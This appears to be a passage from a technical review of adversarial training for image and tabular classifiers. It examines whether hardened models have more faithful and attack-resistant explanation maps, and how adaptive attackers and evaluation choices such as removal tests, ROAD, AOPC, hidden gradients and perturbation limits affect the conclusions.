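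For example, suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and one strong feature equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also 100 weak features, each equal to 0.2 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the noise in the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the sign of the average is correct 97.7% of the time. A normally trained model will therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

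If an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.4, the average of the weak features shifts from 0.2 times the label to $-0.2$ times the label, and its sign is correct only 2.3% of the time. The attacker can't flip the strong feature, because that would take a change of more than 1. A model that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 90% of the time with or without the attack. This is 7.7 points below the accuracy of the weak features without an attack, and more training data would not close the gap. The model's explanation map also changes, from 100 faint features to a single strong one.

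*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified model on data drawn from overlapping bell curves. It proves that adversarial training lowers the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data, except in one special case where accuracy does not drop.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes a different explanation to Nakkiran: classifiers have to be more complex to resist attacks, so accuracy falls when the available models are too simple. Both explanations can be true. A larger network can't make a weak feature safe to use, but it may find strong features that a small network misses.

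The clean accuracy lost for each point of resistance gained also rises steeply. Chen, Huang and colleagues varied the TRADES weight on a small network. Going from normal training to the lowest weight reduced clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by 23.6 points. Doubling the weight from 5 to 10 reduced clean accuracy by another 4.2 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 0.9. A developer with a small network may therefore do best with a weight well below the maximum.

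The ordinary models of Hahnemann and colleagues lost a lot of accuracy by the standards of the field. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with normally trained models of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images, and the largest gap was 15.8 points. In Hahnemann and colleagues' tests, ResNet20 also lost 15.8 points with PGD-AT, and it lost 17.3 with MART. The most robust model on the leaderboard, a far larger network, classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.3% under a standard set of strong attacks.

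So a developer who can use a bigger network may not have to give up 12 to 17 points of clean accuracy. This would also shrink X-TRADES's advantage, which is mainly in clean accuracy. But such leaderboards record only predictions, and Hahnemann and colleagues tested only ResNet20, so it is unknown whether Grad-CAM maps stay as stable in the larger hardened models.

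## Whether hardened models have more faithful explanations

Ordinary adversarial training kept the attacker's square out of nearly every Grad-CAM map, but this doesn't show that the maps describe the model correctly. The usual test of faithfulness is to remove the features that a map ranks highest and see how quickly the prediction changes. It should change quickly if it depends on those features. Hardened models often do better on this test than normal ones, but the result is hard to interpret because hardening changes the model as well as the map, and some models' predictions change faster than others' whatever order the features are removed in.

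### How removal tests work

The simplest version of the test blacks out pixels in order of importance. But a network trained on whole photographs may react to the black patches themselves. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, add that a black patch can also carry meaning, such as darkness in a picture of a matchstick.

One solution, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), trains a new model on images with the pixels missing, so that the holes are familiar. This takes a lot of computation, and the new model isn't the one that needs explaining. ROAD (remove and debias) keeps the original model and fills each gap with an average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise. Bhusal and colleagues use ROAD and summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

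$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removal steps and $L$ is the number of steps. The score is high if the model's performance drops early, which suggests that the map ranked the decisive pixels first.

### Bhusal and colleagues' results

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues used three datasets to compare normal training, ordinary adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block in the network. The block blurs the activation grids after an early layer, mixes them and adds the result to the original grids. This is meant to suppress fine variations that would make the gradient unstable.

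The explanation scores come from 1,000 images per dataset that all three models classified correctly. In the table, higher ROAD scores are better. Relative output stability (ROS) measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the model's outputs, and lower is better.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | ROAD, gradient | ROAD, Integrated Gradients | ROS, gradient | ROS, Integrated Gradients |
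|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, normal | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 11.77 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 2.54 | 4.36 |
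| Imagenette, normal | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2.74 | 5.56 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| Imagenette, with smoothing | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 2.77 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training raised the ROAD score in three of the six comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it by 0.01 in two. The clearest gains were for Integrated Gradients, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Imagenette. The scores have no error margins, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance. Clean accuracy fell by about 10 points on the two smaller datasets and by 25.5 points on Imagenette.

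The Imagenette model is a poor example of a hardened model, because it still classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly. The attack used to train it moved each pixel by 2/255 per step, although the total change was limited to 1/255, so it could do little more than jump between the two ends of the allowed range.

Smoothing made little difference to faithfulness overall. It raised the gradient map's score on Imagenette from 0.13 to 0.19 but lowered the score for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST from 0.31 to 0.28.

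ROS got worse with adversarial training in all six comparisons, which is the basis for Bhusal and colleagues' finding that this training can make maps less stable. The formula makes this less alarming than it sounds:

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'}\; \frac{\big\|\big(h(x) - h(x')\big)/h(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|F(x) - F(x')\|,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The division by $h(x)$ is pixel by pixel, $x'$ is a nearby input with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Adversarial training makes the outputs change less, which shrinks the denominator. Suppose a small change to an image moves a normal model's outputs by 1 and its map by 10%, and moves a hardened model's outputs by 0.4 and its map by 5%. The hardened model's map changes half as much, but its ratio is 0.125 compared with the normal model's 0.10, so it gets the worse score.

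The numerator also penalises sparse maps. A pixel whose score goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that goes from 1 to 2, and hardened models' maps have more pixels near zero. The Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and 1 if a single pixel has the entire score, rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette. ROS for the same maps worsened by 19% on Fashion-MNIST and 5% on Imagenette.

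Bhusal and colleagues compared maps before and after adding random noise to the image, without dividing by the change in output. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets, and smoothing made them more stable still. The study didn't include an explanation attack, so none of these results show how well the maps would resist deliberate manipulation.

### Removal scores depend on the model

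A removal test is a reasonable way to compare two maps of the same model, but it is much less reliable for comparing maps of different models, because the best possible score can differ between models.

Suppose an input has four features and a model outputs 1 if the first is present and 0 otherwise. A perfect map ranks that feature first, so removing the top-ranked feature drops the output to 0, and the AOPC is 4/5. A second model outputs 1 as long as any of the four is present. Its output drops only when the last feature is removed, so its AOPC is 1/5 for every possible map. The second model's map could be just as accurate as the first's and still score a quarter as much.

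Hardening can cause this kind of difference. In the earlier example of one strong feature and 100 weak ones, the normal model used the weak features and the hardened model used the strong one. Removing any five weak features lowers the normal model's accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.4%, while removing the strong feature lowers the hardened model's accuracy from 90% to chance. Even if both models had perfect maps, a removal test would strongly favour the hardened one. The sparser maps of hardened models suggest that a similar effect may explain part of the gains in ROAD.

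*Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates the problem with toy models and warns that it may undermine comparisons between models in many influential studies. The paper proposes rescaling each score using the lowest and highest scores possible for that model. Finding those limits takes a lot of computation, since even ten features have 3.6 million possible orders.

A model's confidence also matters. Nourelahi and colleagues used two removal tests to compare nine explanation methods on 12 ImageNet networks, including normal and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. Deletion blanks out the most important pixels first and measures the area under the class-probability curve, so lower is better. Insertion, like Joo and colleagues' pixel test, adds the most important pixels to a blank image, so higher is better. For all types of explanation method, hardened models scored better on Deletion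 and normal models scored better on Insertion.

A faithful map should do well on both Deletion and Insertion, so the contradiction may come from differences in the models' confidence. The hardened models were less confident, with an average probability of 0.56 for ResNet-50 compared with 0.89 for the normal version. If the probability falls steadily to zero during Deletion, the area under the curve is 0.28 for the hardened model and 0.45 for the normal one. The areas are the same if it rises steadily from zero during Insertion. A smaller area is better on Deletion and a larger one is better on Insertion, so the hardened model scores better on the first test and worse on the second. Across the networks, average confidence and average Deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using either test on models whose confidence differs.

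This also makes it hard to interpret a result in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model did much worse on Insertion than a model trained directly for good Insertion and Deletion scores, but the gap on Deletion was smaller or absent. If the hardened model was less confident, as such models usually are, that alone could produce this pattern.

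ROAD has less of this problem if $f$ is accuracy, as in Bhusal and colleagues' description, because all three models start at 100% on images they all classify correctly. It would still give a better score to a model that relies on few pixels.

Nourelahi and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 models trained on a mix of normal and altered images, a method called AdvProp. These models were as confident as the normal one, at 0.90 and 0.91, which makes the comparison fairer. They did better than the normal model on Insertion and about the same on Deletion, which is weak evidence that training on altered images makes maps somewhat more faithful.

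### Comparisons within each model

A simple way to allow for differences between models is to compare each model's results with those from a random order of removal, or from the best order available. Two older studies report the numbers needed to do this.

Yeh and colleagues measured the infidelity of explanations for a normal MNIST network and an adversarially trained one. Infidelity is the error when an explanation is used to predict how changing the input affects the network's output. It was five to nine times lower for the adversarially trained network with every explanation method, falling from 2.42 to 0.36 for gradient maps and from 1.78 to 0.21 for Integrated Gradients.

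But infidelity is a squared error in the model's outputs, so dividing all the outputs by 2.6 would lower it almost sevenfold without changing a single predicted class. The study also includes a map designed to have the lowest possible infidelity for each network. Hardening lowered that map's infidelity from 0.46 to 0.06. The gradient map's infidelity was about 5 times the minimum in the normal network and 6 times in the hardened one. For Integrated Gradients, the ratio fell from 3.9 to 3.5. Hardening therefore barely changed how faithful these maps were relative to the best possible map. The hardened network may have been easier to describe, or its outputs may have varied less.

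Yeh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. For two classes and the logistic loss, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x)\big] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\| + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|H(x+\delta)\|\Big]$$

Adversarial training minimises the left side of the inequality, and the right side contains the gradient and the curvature. They infer that the training effectively penalises both, but the right side is only an upper bound, so training can lower the left side without lowering the curvature.

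The evidence from text is stronger. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces REGEX, which trains a language model to keep its predictions steady when its word representations change slightly, and penalises large input gradients. It also trains the model's attention weights to match its Integrated Gradients map. The tests cover six sets of reviews and include a random ranking of the words. The table shows sufficiency, which here measures how well the top-ranked words alone preserve the prediction, so higher is better, unlike in the EGAT experiments.

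| Reviews | Random, normal | Random, REGEX | Integrated Gradients, normal | Integrated Gradients, REGEX | DeepLIFT, normal | DeepLIFT, REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (films) | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| IMDB (films) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Yelp | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Amazon, digital music | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
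| Amazon, pantry | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Amazon, instruments | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

On the instrument reviews, the score for random words more than tripled. A random ranking can't have become more faithful, so the increase must come from the model, which now needs fewer words to reach the same answer. The same increase accounts for most of the apparent improvement in Integrated Gradients on those reviews. On the pantry reviews, Integrated Gradients nearly doubled its score but ended up slightly below random.

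DeepLIFT, however, beat random by 0.16 to 0.47 with REGEX, compared with at most 0.06 without it. That looks like a real gain in faithfulness, and most of it seems to come from the robustness training. On SST, removing the robustness training lowered DeepLIFT's sufficiency from 0.71 to 0.42, the normal model's score, while removing the attention part lowered it only to 0.64.

Comprehensiveness, the effect of removing the top words, got worse for Integrated Gradients, falling from 0.25 to 0.17 on the pantry reviews and from 0.29 to 0.19 on the instrument reviews. The random ranking's score also fell on both, so this drop too is at least partly due to a change in the model.

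### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is to build data whose relevant features are known in advance. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made images with a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other, so that only the digit determined the class. They randomly chose which half went on top. The gradient maps of normal networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

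This is good evidence that hardening makes gradient maps more useful, but the normal network's map wasn't necessarily wrong. That network has to recognise digits in either half, so its score may really be sensitive to small changes in the meaningless half. The hardened network has probably learned to ignore such changes. If so, hardening improved the model, and the map correctly reflects that improvement.

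On ordinary image datasets, Shah and colleagues used a version of remove-and-retrain. They trained one new network on only the pixels that a map ranked highest and another on only those it ranked lowest, then compared their accuracy. The top-ranked pixels were consistently more informative for hardened models, while the bottom-ranked ones were sometimes more informative for normal models. This shows that a hardened model's map highlights pixels that reveal the label, but it doesn't prove that the model uses them.

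Nourelahi and colleagues checked whether maps marked the object inside a box drawn by a person. Hardening clearly helped the gradient-based methods, but made no significant difference to Grad-CAM and related methods, or to methods that alter the image. So although adversarial training can protect Grad-CAM maps from attack, it doesn't seem to make them better at finding the object. But if a model relies on the background, a correct map of it would score poorly on this test, as it would on any comparison with human annotations.

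### Why people's ratings don't settle it

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a map from each of the three models, without knowing which model was which. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

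| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

These ratings measure how convincing the maps were. The students could not know what each model relied on, so they could only judge whether a map looked like a sensible reason. Some praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better. A program that traces the object's outline without access to the model might well get high ratings too. The students also trusted the hardened models' classifications more, although those models were about 10 points less accurate on both datasets.

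*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) suggests that people might prefer hardened models' gradient maps because they tend to resemble the image, which may be why they seem easier to interpret.

People can help test faithfulness if they are asked a question with a right answer, as in Yeh and colleagues' bird-and-frog experiment. Repeating that test with normal and hardened models would show whether the maps people prefer also help them understand the model.

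### Advice on how to change a decision

A rejected loan applicant may care less about an explanation map than about what to change. Recourse methods search for a small change to the application that would reverse the decision. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, compared these recommendations for normal and adversarially trained models on credit, income and bail data. They measured the size of the recommended change ("cost") and how often the search produced a change that worked ("validity").

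The more strongly a model was hardened, the more effort it took to follow the advice and the less often the advice was valid. On average, validity fell to zero once the training limit $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.2. Making the networks deeper or wider didn't noticeably change the gap between normal and hardened models.

This follows fairly directly from the training. If no change of up to 0.2 in any feature can reverse a decision, any advice that works must involve changing at least one feature by more than 0.2. The searches had a limited budget, so zero validity means they found nothing within it, and a larger change might still have worked.

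This doesn't make the explanations unfaithful, because the advice correctly reflects a model whose decisions are harder to change. Some of the easier advice for the normal model may have worked only by exploiting the sensitivity that hardening is supposed to remove. But the hardened model's advice is harder for applicants to follow, so a lender who hardens a model to protect its explanations should also check whether rejected applicants still have a realistic way to get approved.

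### The missing experiment

All these tests measured hardened models' faithfulness on unattacked inputs. Hahnemann and colleagues did attack the maps, but measured only how much the maps changed. A brief literature search found no test of faithfulness on attacked inputs for ordinary adversarial training or its explanation-aware extensions.

Joo and colleagues came closest when they ran their pixel test using the pixel order from an attacked image's map. But their main method trains on random noise, the pixels came from the original image instead of the attacked one, and the score depends on the model's confidence. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) reports a removal test after a different manipulation, retraining the model so that its gradients point to a corner of the image. Gradient-based maps then did much worse on the test, while accuracy stayed the same. This shows that manipulation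 can destroy faithfulness, but adversarial training isn't designed to stop someone who can retrain the model.

The experiment would need several copies of one network with normal training, ordinary adversarial training and X-TRADES. The researchers would run a strong prediction-preserving attack on each copy separately, then remove pixels from both the clean image and the attacked one, in the order given by each image's own map. Each removal score $S$ should be relative to what is possible for that model and image:

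$$\frac{S(\text{map}) - S(\text{random order})}{S(\text{best order found}) - S(\text{random order})}$$

This score is 0 for a map that does no better than chance and 1 for the best order a search can find. Applying the attacked map's order to the clean image as well would show whether the map misleads someone who thinks they are looking at an ordinary picture.

Infidelity would be a useful second measure. Yeh and colleagues define a worst-case version,

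$$\max_{\|u\|\le r}\;\mathrm{INFD}(h,\, x+u)$$

which is the infidelity at whichever nearby input has the least faithful map. Dividing it by the average squared change in output would stop a model from scoring well just because its outputs vary less.

If hardening keeps explanations faithful under attack, the hardened model's removal score should be high on both clean and attacked images, whereas if it only makes them stable, the score should be similarly low on both. A simpler check would use the images with a digit in one half. An attacker would try to move the map onto the meaningless half without changing the prediction, and the researchers would measure how much of the map stayed on the digit.

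## Attackers who adapt to the defence

In their comparison, Hahnemann and colleagues tested each explanation-aware model against the kind of attack it had trained on. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, can instead look for an attack that the training left out, such as one with a different goal or target map. Other attackers tamper with the model or its training data instead of the input.

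### Longer attacks

Forging an explanation map takes more steps than forcing a wrong prediction. Hahnemann and colleagues measured this with dual attacks. Forging the map took at least 200 steps, while accuracy was below 1% after five, judging by the scale of their plot.

Short tests can therefore make a defence look much better than it is. With the cut-off of 0.084 for the square, a short attack that brings every map to a distance of 0.10 has a fooling rate of 0%, while a longer one that brings them all to 0.05 has a rate of 100%. The 7-step tests by Ivankay and colleagues probably understate what an attacker using more steps could do to Integrated Gradients maps.

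The model in the convergence experiment was almost certainly undefended, given its low accuracy, and a hardened model's explanation maps might take more steps to change. The final tests used 500 steps, which leaves some margin. A tester could check whether 500 is enough by doubling the number of steps until the fooling rate stops rising.

### A different target map

An explanation-aware defence trains against a particular target map, but an attacker can choose a different one. To test whether this matters, Hahnemann and colleagues trained some models against dual attacks that tried to highlight the left half of the image and others against attacks on the right half, then tested every model with both targets. The fooling rate was never above 1.0%, even when the attack targeted the half that the model had not been trained to defend, so the developer may not need to guess the target correctly.

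The attacker still changed the maps noticeably, but did not get them close enough to either half for the attack to count as successful. For X-PGD-AT, the correlation between clean and attacked maps was about 0.7, compared with 0.86 when the target was the square.

The attack was also less effective against predictions. Accuracy under attack was 49% to 57%, compared with 26% to 30% for the same four methods when the target was the square. Highlighting half an image requires a large change to the map, which may have left the attacker less able to change the prediction. The threshold for the left half is also less certain, because the annotators agreed less about which maps were close to that target (a kappa of 0.45, compared with 0.73 for the square).

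All of these were dual attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether protection carries over between targets when the attacker preserves the prediction, which is where most explanation-aware methods failed. Both targets were also large, simple shapes, so the experiment didn't test a small shift to a plausible but wrong part of the picture.

### A different goal

Switching goals matters much more than switching targets. Hahnemann and colleagues trained each explanation-aware method on six kinds of attack and tested every resulting model on all of them. Each cell in the table gives the fooling rate (%) under a prediction-preserving attack with the square as its target and, in brackets, the accuracy (%) under a dual attack with the same target.

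| Attack used in training | X-PGD-AT | X-TRADES | X-MART | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 0.2 (28.1) | 0.4 (22.2) | 0.2 (35.6) | 0.2 (28.0) |
| Explanation-preserving | 0.0 (36.8) | 0.0 (31.8) | 0.2 (38.2) | 0.2 (34.3) |
| Prediction-preserving, square | 99.9 (0.2) | 0.2 (3.0) | 69.2 (13.5) | 98.3 (0.3) |
| Prediction-preserving, untargeted | 99.2 (0.1) | 2.9 (15.1) | 32.5 (14.0) | 98.6 (0.3) |
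| Dual, square | 1.3 (26.0) | 0.0 (29.2) | 0.0 (29.5) | 0.4 (28.5) |
| Dual, untargeted | 1.6 (27.6) | 0.1 (31.1) | 0.0 (35.8) | 0.5 (30.6) |

For three of the four methods, training on the prediction-preserving attack was the worst defence against it. RAR, for example, had a fooling rate of 98.3% when trained on that attack and 0.4% when trained on dual attacks. Every model trained on examples that caused wrong predictions had a fooling rate of 1.6% or below, regardless of how those examples affected the map.

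This fits the idea that prediction-preserving examples teach a model to rely on helpful perturbations. It also weakens the case for the map term, because the models seem to get most of their protection from learning to resist wrong predictions. X-PGD-AT with explanation-preserving examples had an accuracy of 75.0% on clean inputs and 36.8% under dual attack. Ordinary PGD-AT had 76.1% and 35.1%, and took about a sixth of the time per epoch.

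X-TRADES is again the exception, but only while the attacker's goal stays the same. The version trained on prediction-preserving attacks with the square had a clean accuracy of 88.1%, the highest of any hardened model in the study. Under a dual attack, its accuracy fell to 3.0%, though the attacker's chosen square still appeared in only 0.1% of its maps.

An attacker who doesn't need to produce a particular explanation map does better. Under an untargeted dual attack, that model's maps moved by 0.068 on average, compared with 0.018 for an X-TRADES model trained on the same attack. Some of this movement may be legitimate, since a map that explains a new prediction should look different.

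### A different measure of success

A test can also understate the danger if the attacker optimises an ineffective loss. The choice of prediction loss, which greatly affected dual attacks, also matters for explanation-preserving attacks. On undefended models, Hahnemann and colleagues found that pushing predictions away from the true class left accuracy at 62.8%, while pushing them towards the most probable wrong class lowered it to zero. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that an undefended model was fairly safe.

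Attackers who target the map mainly choose between making the scores as different as possible from the originals (a distance-based attack) and trying to push the most important features out of the top group (a ranking-based attack). Chen, Guo and colleagues tested R2ET, which widens the gaps between important and unimportant features, against both. The table gives the percentage of top features that stayed in the top group, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

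| Dataset | No defence, ranking | No defence, distance | Adversarial training, ranking | Adversarial training, distance | R2ET, ranking | R2ET, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 87.7 | 68.4 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 94.0 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 80.4 | 90.5 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 99.7 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 63.9 | 85.7 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 68.3 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
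| ROCT | 71.9 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 72.9 | 79.3 | 70.9 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 81.0 | 71.6 | 91.3 |
| BP | 69.4 | 88.9 | 72.0 | 89.0 | 71.5 | 89.9 |

The ranking attack usually did more damage than the distance attack, and sometimes much more. On the ADHD brain networks, it displaced more than half of the undefended model's top 50 features, while the distance attack displaced fewer than a fifth.

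Whether a defence appears to help can depend on the attack used to test it. On the Adult dataset, adversarial training looks slightly better than no defence under the distance attack (91.4% compared with 87.7%) but much worse under the ranking attack (68.4% compared with 87.6%), even though this fast version of adversarial training took its training inputs from the ranking attack.

The distance attack is sometimes stronger than the ranking attack. On ROCT, a set of retinal scans where the explanation scored internal neurons instead of pixels, it did more damage to every defended model. A careful tester would run both attacks and keep the more damaging result for each image.

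Even the ranking attack may be weaker than it could be, because it lowers the total gap between the top features and the rest. Suppose the top two features score 0.9 and 0.5 and a third scores 0.4. Lowering the first score to 0.5 removes most of the total gap but leaves the same two features on top. Lowering the second score to 0.39 reduces the total gap much less but changes which features the user sees. Chen, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the total can reach its minimum without any pair of features changing places.

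### A different explanation method

Hahnemann and colleagues attacked only Grad-CAM maps, so their results don't show whether the hardened models would protect other maps. Chen, Guo and colleagues offer some evidence. They trained models to have stable gradient maps, then used the ranking attack to test SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps too. The table again gives the percentage of top features that stayed in the top group.

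| Dataset | Gradient, no defence | Gradient, R2ET | SmoothGrad, no defence | SmoothGrad, R2ET | Integrated Gradients, no defence | Integrated Gradients, R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 92.1 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 84.4 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 99.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 85.7 | 67.9 | 88.5 | 82.8 | 90.4 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 71.6 | 39.0 | 67.2 | 56.9 | 65.8 |
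| BP | 69.4 | 71.5 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 60.8 | 65.0 |

The protection mostly carried over. On MNIST and ADHD, it helped all three kinds of map, though Integrated Gradients least. The benefit to SmoothGrad makes sense because SmoothGrad averages gradients close to the input. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients far from the input, along the path to the baseline, where the training has less control.

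On the Adult dataset, R2ET lowered the stability score of Integrated Gradients maps from 71.8% to 54.0%. Every other defence tested there also made the maps less stable than they were with no defence. Chen, Guo and colleagues write that R2ET and its variants always score highest whatever the explanation method, but here the undefended model scored highest. A developer who plans to show users Integrated Gradients maps should therefore test those maps directly.

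Attacks don't carry over perfectly between explanation methods, and a defender can try to exploit this. In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) consider two ways to do so without retraining the model. The defender can keep a pool of explanation methods and not reveal which one is in use, so that the attacker has to guess, or can average the maps from several methods into one. For the averaged map, Rieger and Hansen assume that the attacker knows which methods went into it and attacks the average itself.

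Maps averaged across explanation methods reportedly resist attack much better than individual maps. In tests without an attack, the average also identified important image regions at least as well as the best single method on all five ImageNet networks.

The triangle inequality gives a limit on what averaging can do. For $J$ explanation methods $h_1, \dots, h_J$,

$$\max_\delta \Big\|\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \big(h_j(x+\delta) - h_j(x)\big)\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \max_\delta \big\|h_j(x+\delta) - h_j(x)\big\|$$

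The average map therefore can't be easier to move than its members are on average. It is harder to move than this limit implies when the maps are vulnerable to different perturbations, because one altered image then can't move them all fully. But the average can still be less stable than its most stable member, so a defender who already has a stable map may lose stability by averaging it with an unstable one. For example, if an attacker can move one map by 1 and another by 0.2, the limit for their average is 0.6.

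Keeping the method secret is a weaker defence because it works only until the attacker learns which methods are in the pool and looks for an input that affects all of them.

### An attacker who knows about the smoothing

*Is your explanation stable?* is one of the few studies to test a defence of explanation maps against an attacker who knows how the defence works. Its method, MeTFA, computes maps for many noisy copies of the input. For each pixel, it averages only the scores that fall inside a confidence interval for the median. With 50 copies and a 95% interval, these are roughly the middle 16 scores. SmoothGrad averages all 50, so a few extreme values can distort its map.

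The researchers attacked three explanation methods on 100 ImageNet images. CAM is the predecessor of Grad-CAM, LRP passes the output score backwards through the network, and MASK searches for a small region that determines the prediction. The table gives the average distance between the resulting map and the attacker's target, so a larger distance is better for the defender.

| Explanation method | No defence | MeTFA, attacker unaware | MeTFA, attacker aware |
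|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

MeTFA roughly tripled the distance for CAM when the attacker didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did know reversed about 58% of that increase. For LRP and MASK, the attacker reversed less than 10%, but MeTFA had also increased the distance much less.

A stronger adaptive attacker may be possible, although the paper describes this one as the strongest. This attacker tried to forge both the unsmoothed and smoothed maps, although only the smoothed one reaches the user. Forging only the smoothed map might have brought it closer to the target. The results also don't include the distance between the target and the map of an unaltered image, so it is unclear how much of the original explanation MeTFA recovered.

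The CAM result is a good reason to test any defence against both naive attackers and attackers who adapt to it. A naive attacker would face a distance of 0.279, but a developer should plan for 0.171 or lower.

### Larger changes and hidden gradients

Hardening applies only up to the perturbation limit used in training. Hahnemann and colleagues trained and tested with the same limit, 8/255, so their results don't show what happens just beyond it. The ATEX tests used larger perturbations, but the training range grew with the attack, so those results don't show it either.

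A defence can also appear to work because the attacker's search fails, even though harmful inputs exist. Most attacks follow gradients, and a model can give them nothing to follow. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 5\,|x_2 - 0.01|$$

At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is $(1, -5)$, and at $x_2 = 0.02$ it is $(1, 5)$. The output is the same at both points, so moving from the first to the second is a prediction-preserving attack. But the map is constant on either side of $x_2 = 0.01$, so an attacker who starts at $x_2 = 0$ and follows the map's derivative never moves. A test that relies on this attacker would report a perfectly stable map, which is wrong if the perturbation limit is 0.02 but correct if it is 0.005.

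ReLU networks have many creases, where the gradient changes abruptly, so researchers attack a smoothed copy. The choice of smoothing is then part of the attack. Hahnemann and colleagues tuned their attack to each hardened model, but they did not search for the best amount of smoothing or report any attacks that work without gradients.

There are still reasons to think that hidden gradients don't explain the main result. The same attack succeeded against at least 98% of the maps from X-PGD-AT and RAR on the same architecture, so it can clearly work on this kind of network. Grad-CAM's activations also give the attacker some signal. Together, these points make a failed search less likely for the ordinary hardened models, but they don't rule one out.

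The R2ET paper has only a brief remark on hidden gradients. In the 2022 version, Chen, Guo and colleagues write that they saw no sign of them, and use this to justify testing only attacks with full access to the model.

A few simple checks would provide better evidence of whether the defence works. Raising the perturbation limit should make the attack more successful. If the target is the explanation map of another image from the same class, an attacker with no limit can always succeed by substituting that image. A defence that still seems to hold at very large limits is therefore probably only blocking the attacker's search. Altered images made for an undefended model shouldn't fool the hardened model more often than a direct attack on it does, and neither should random changes.

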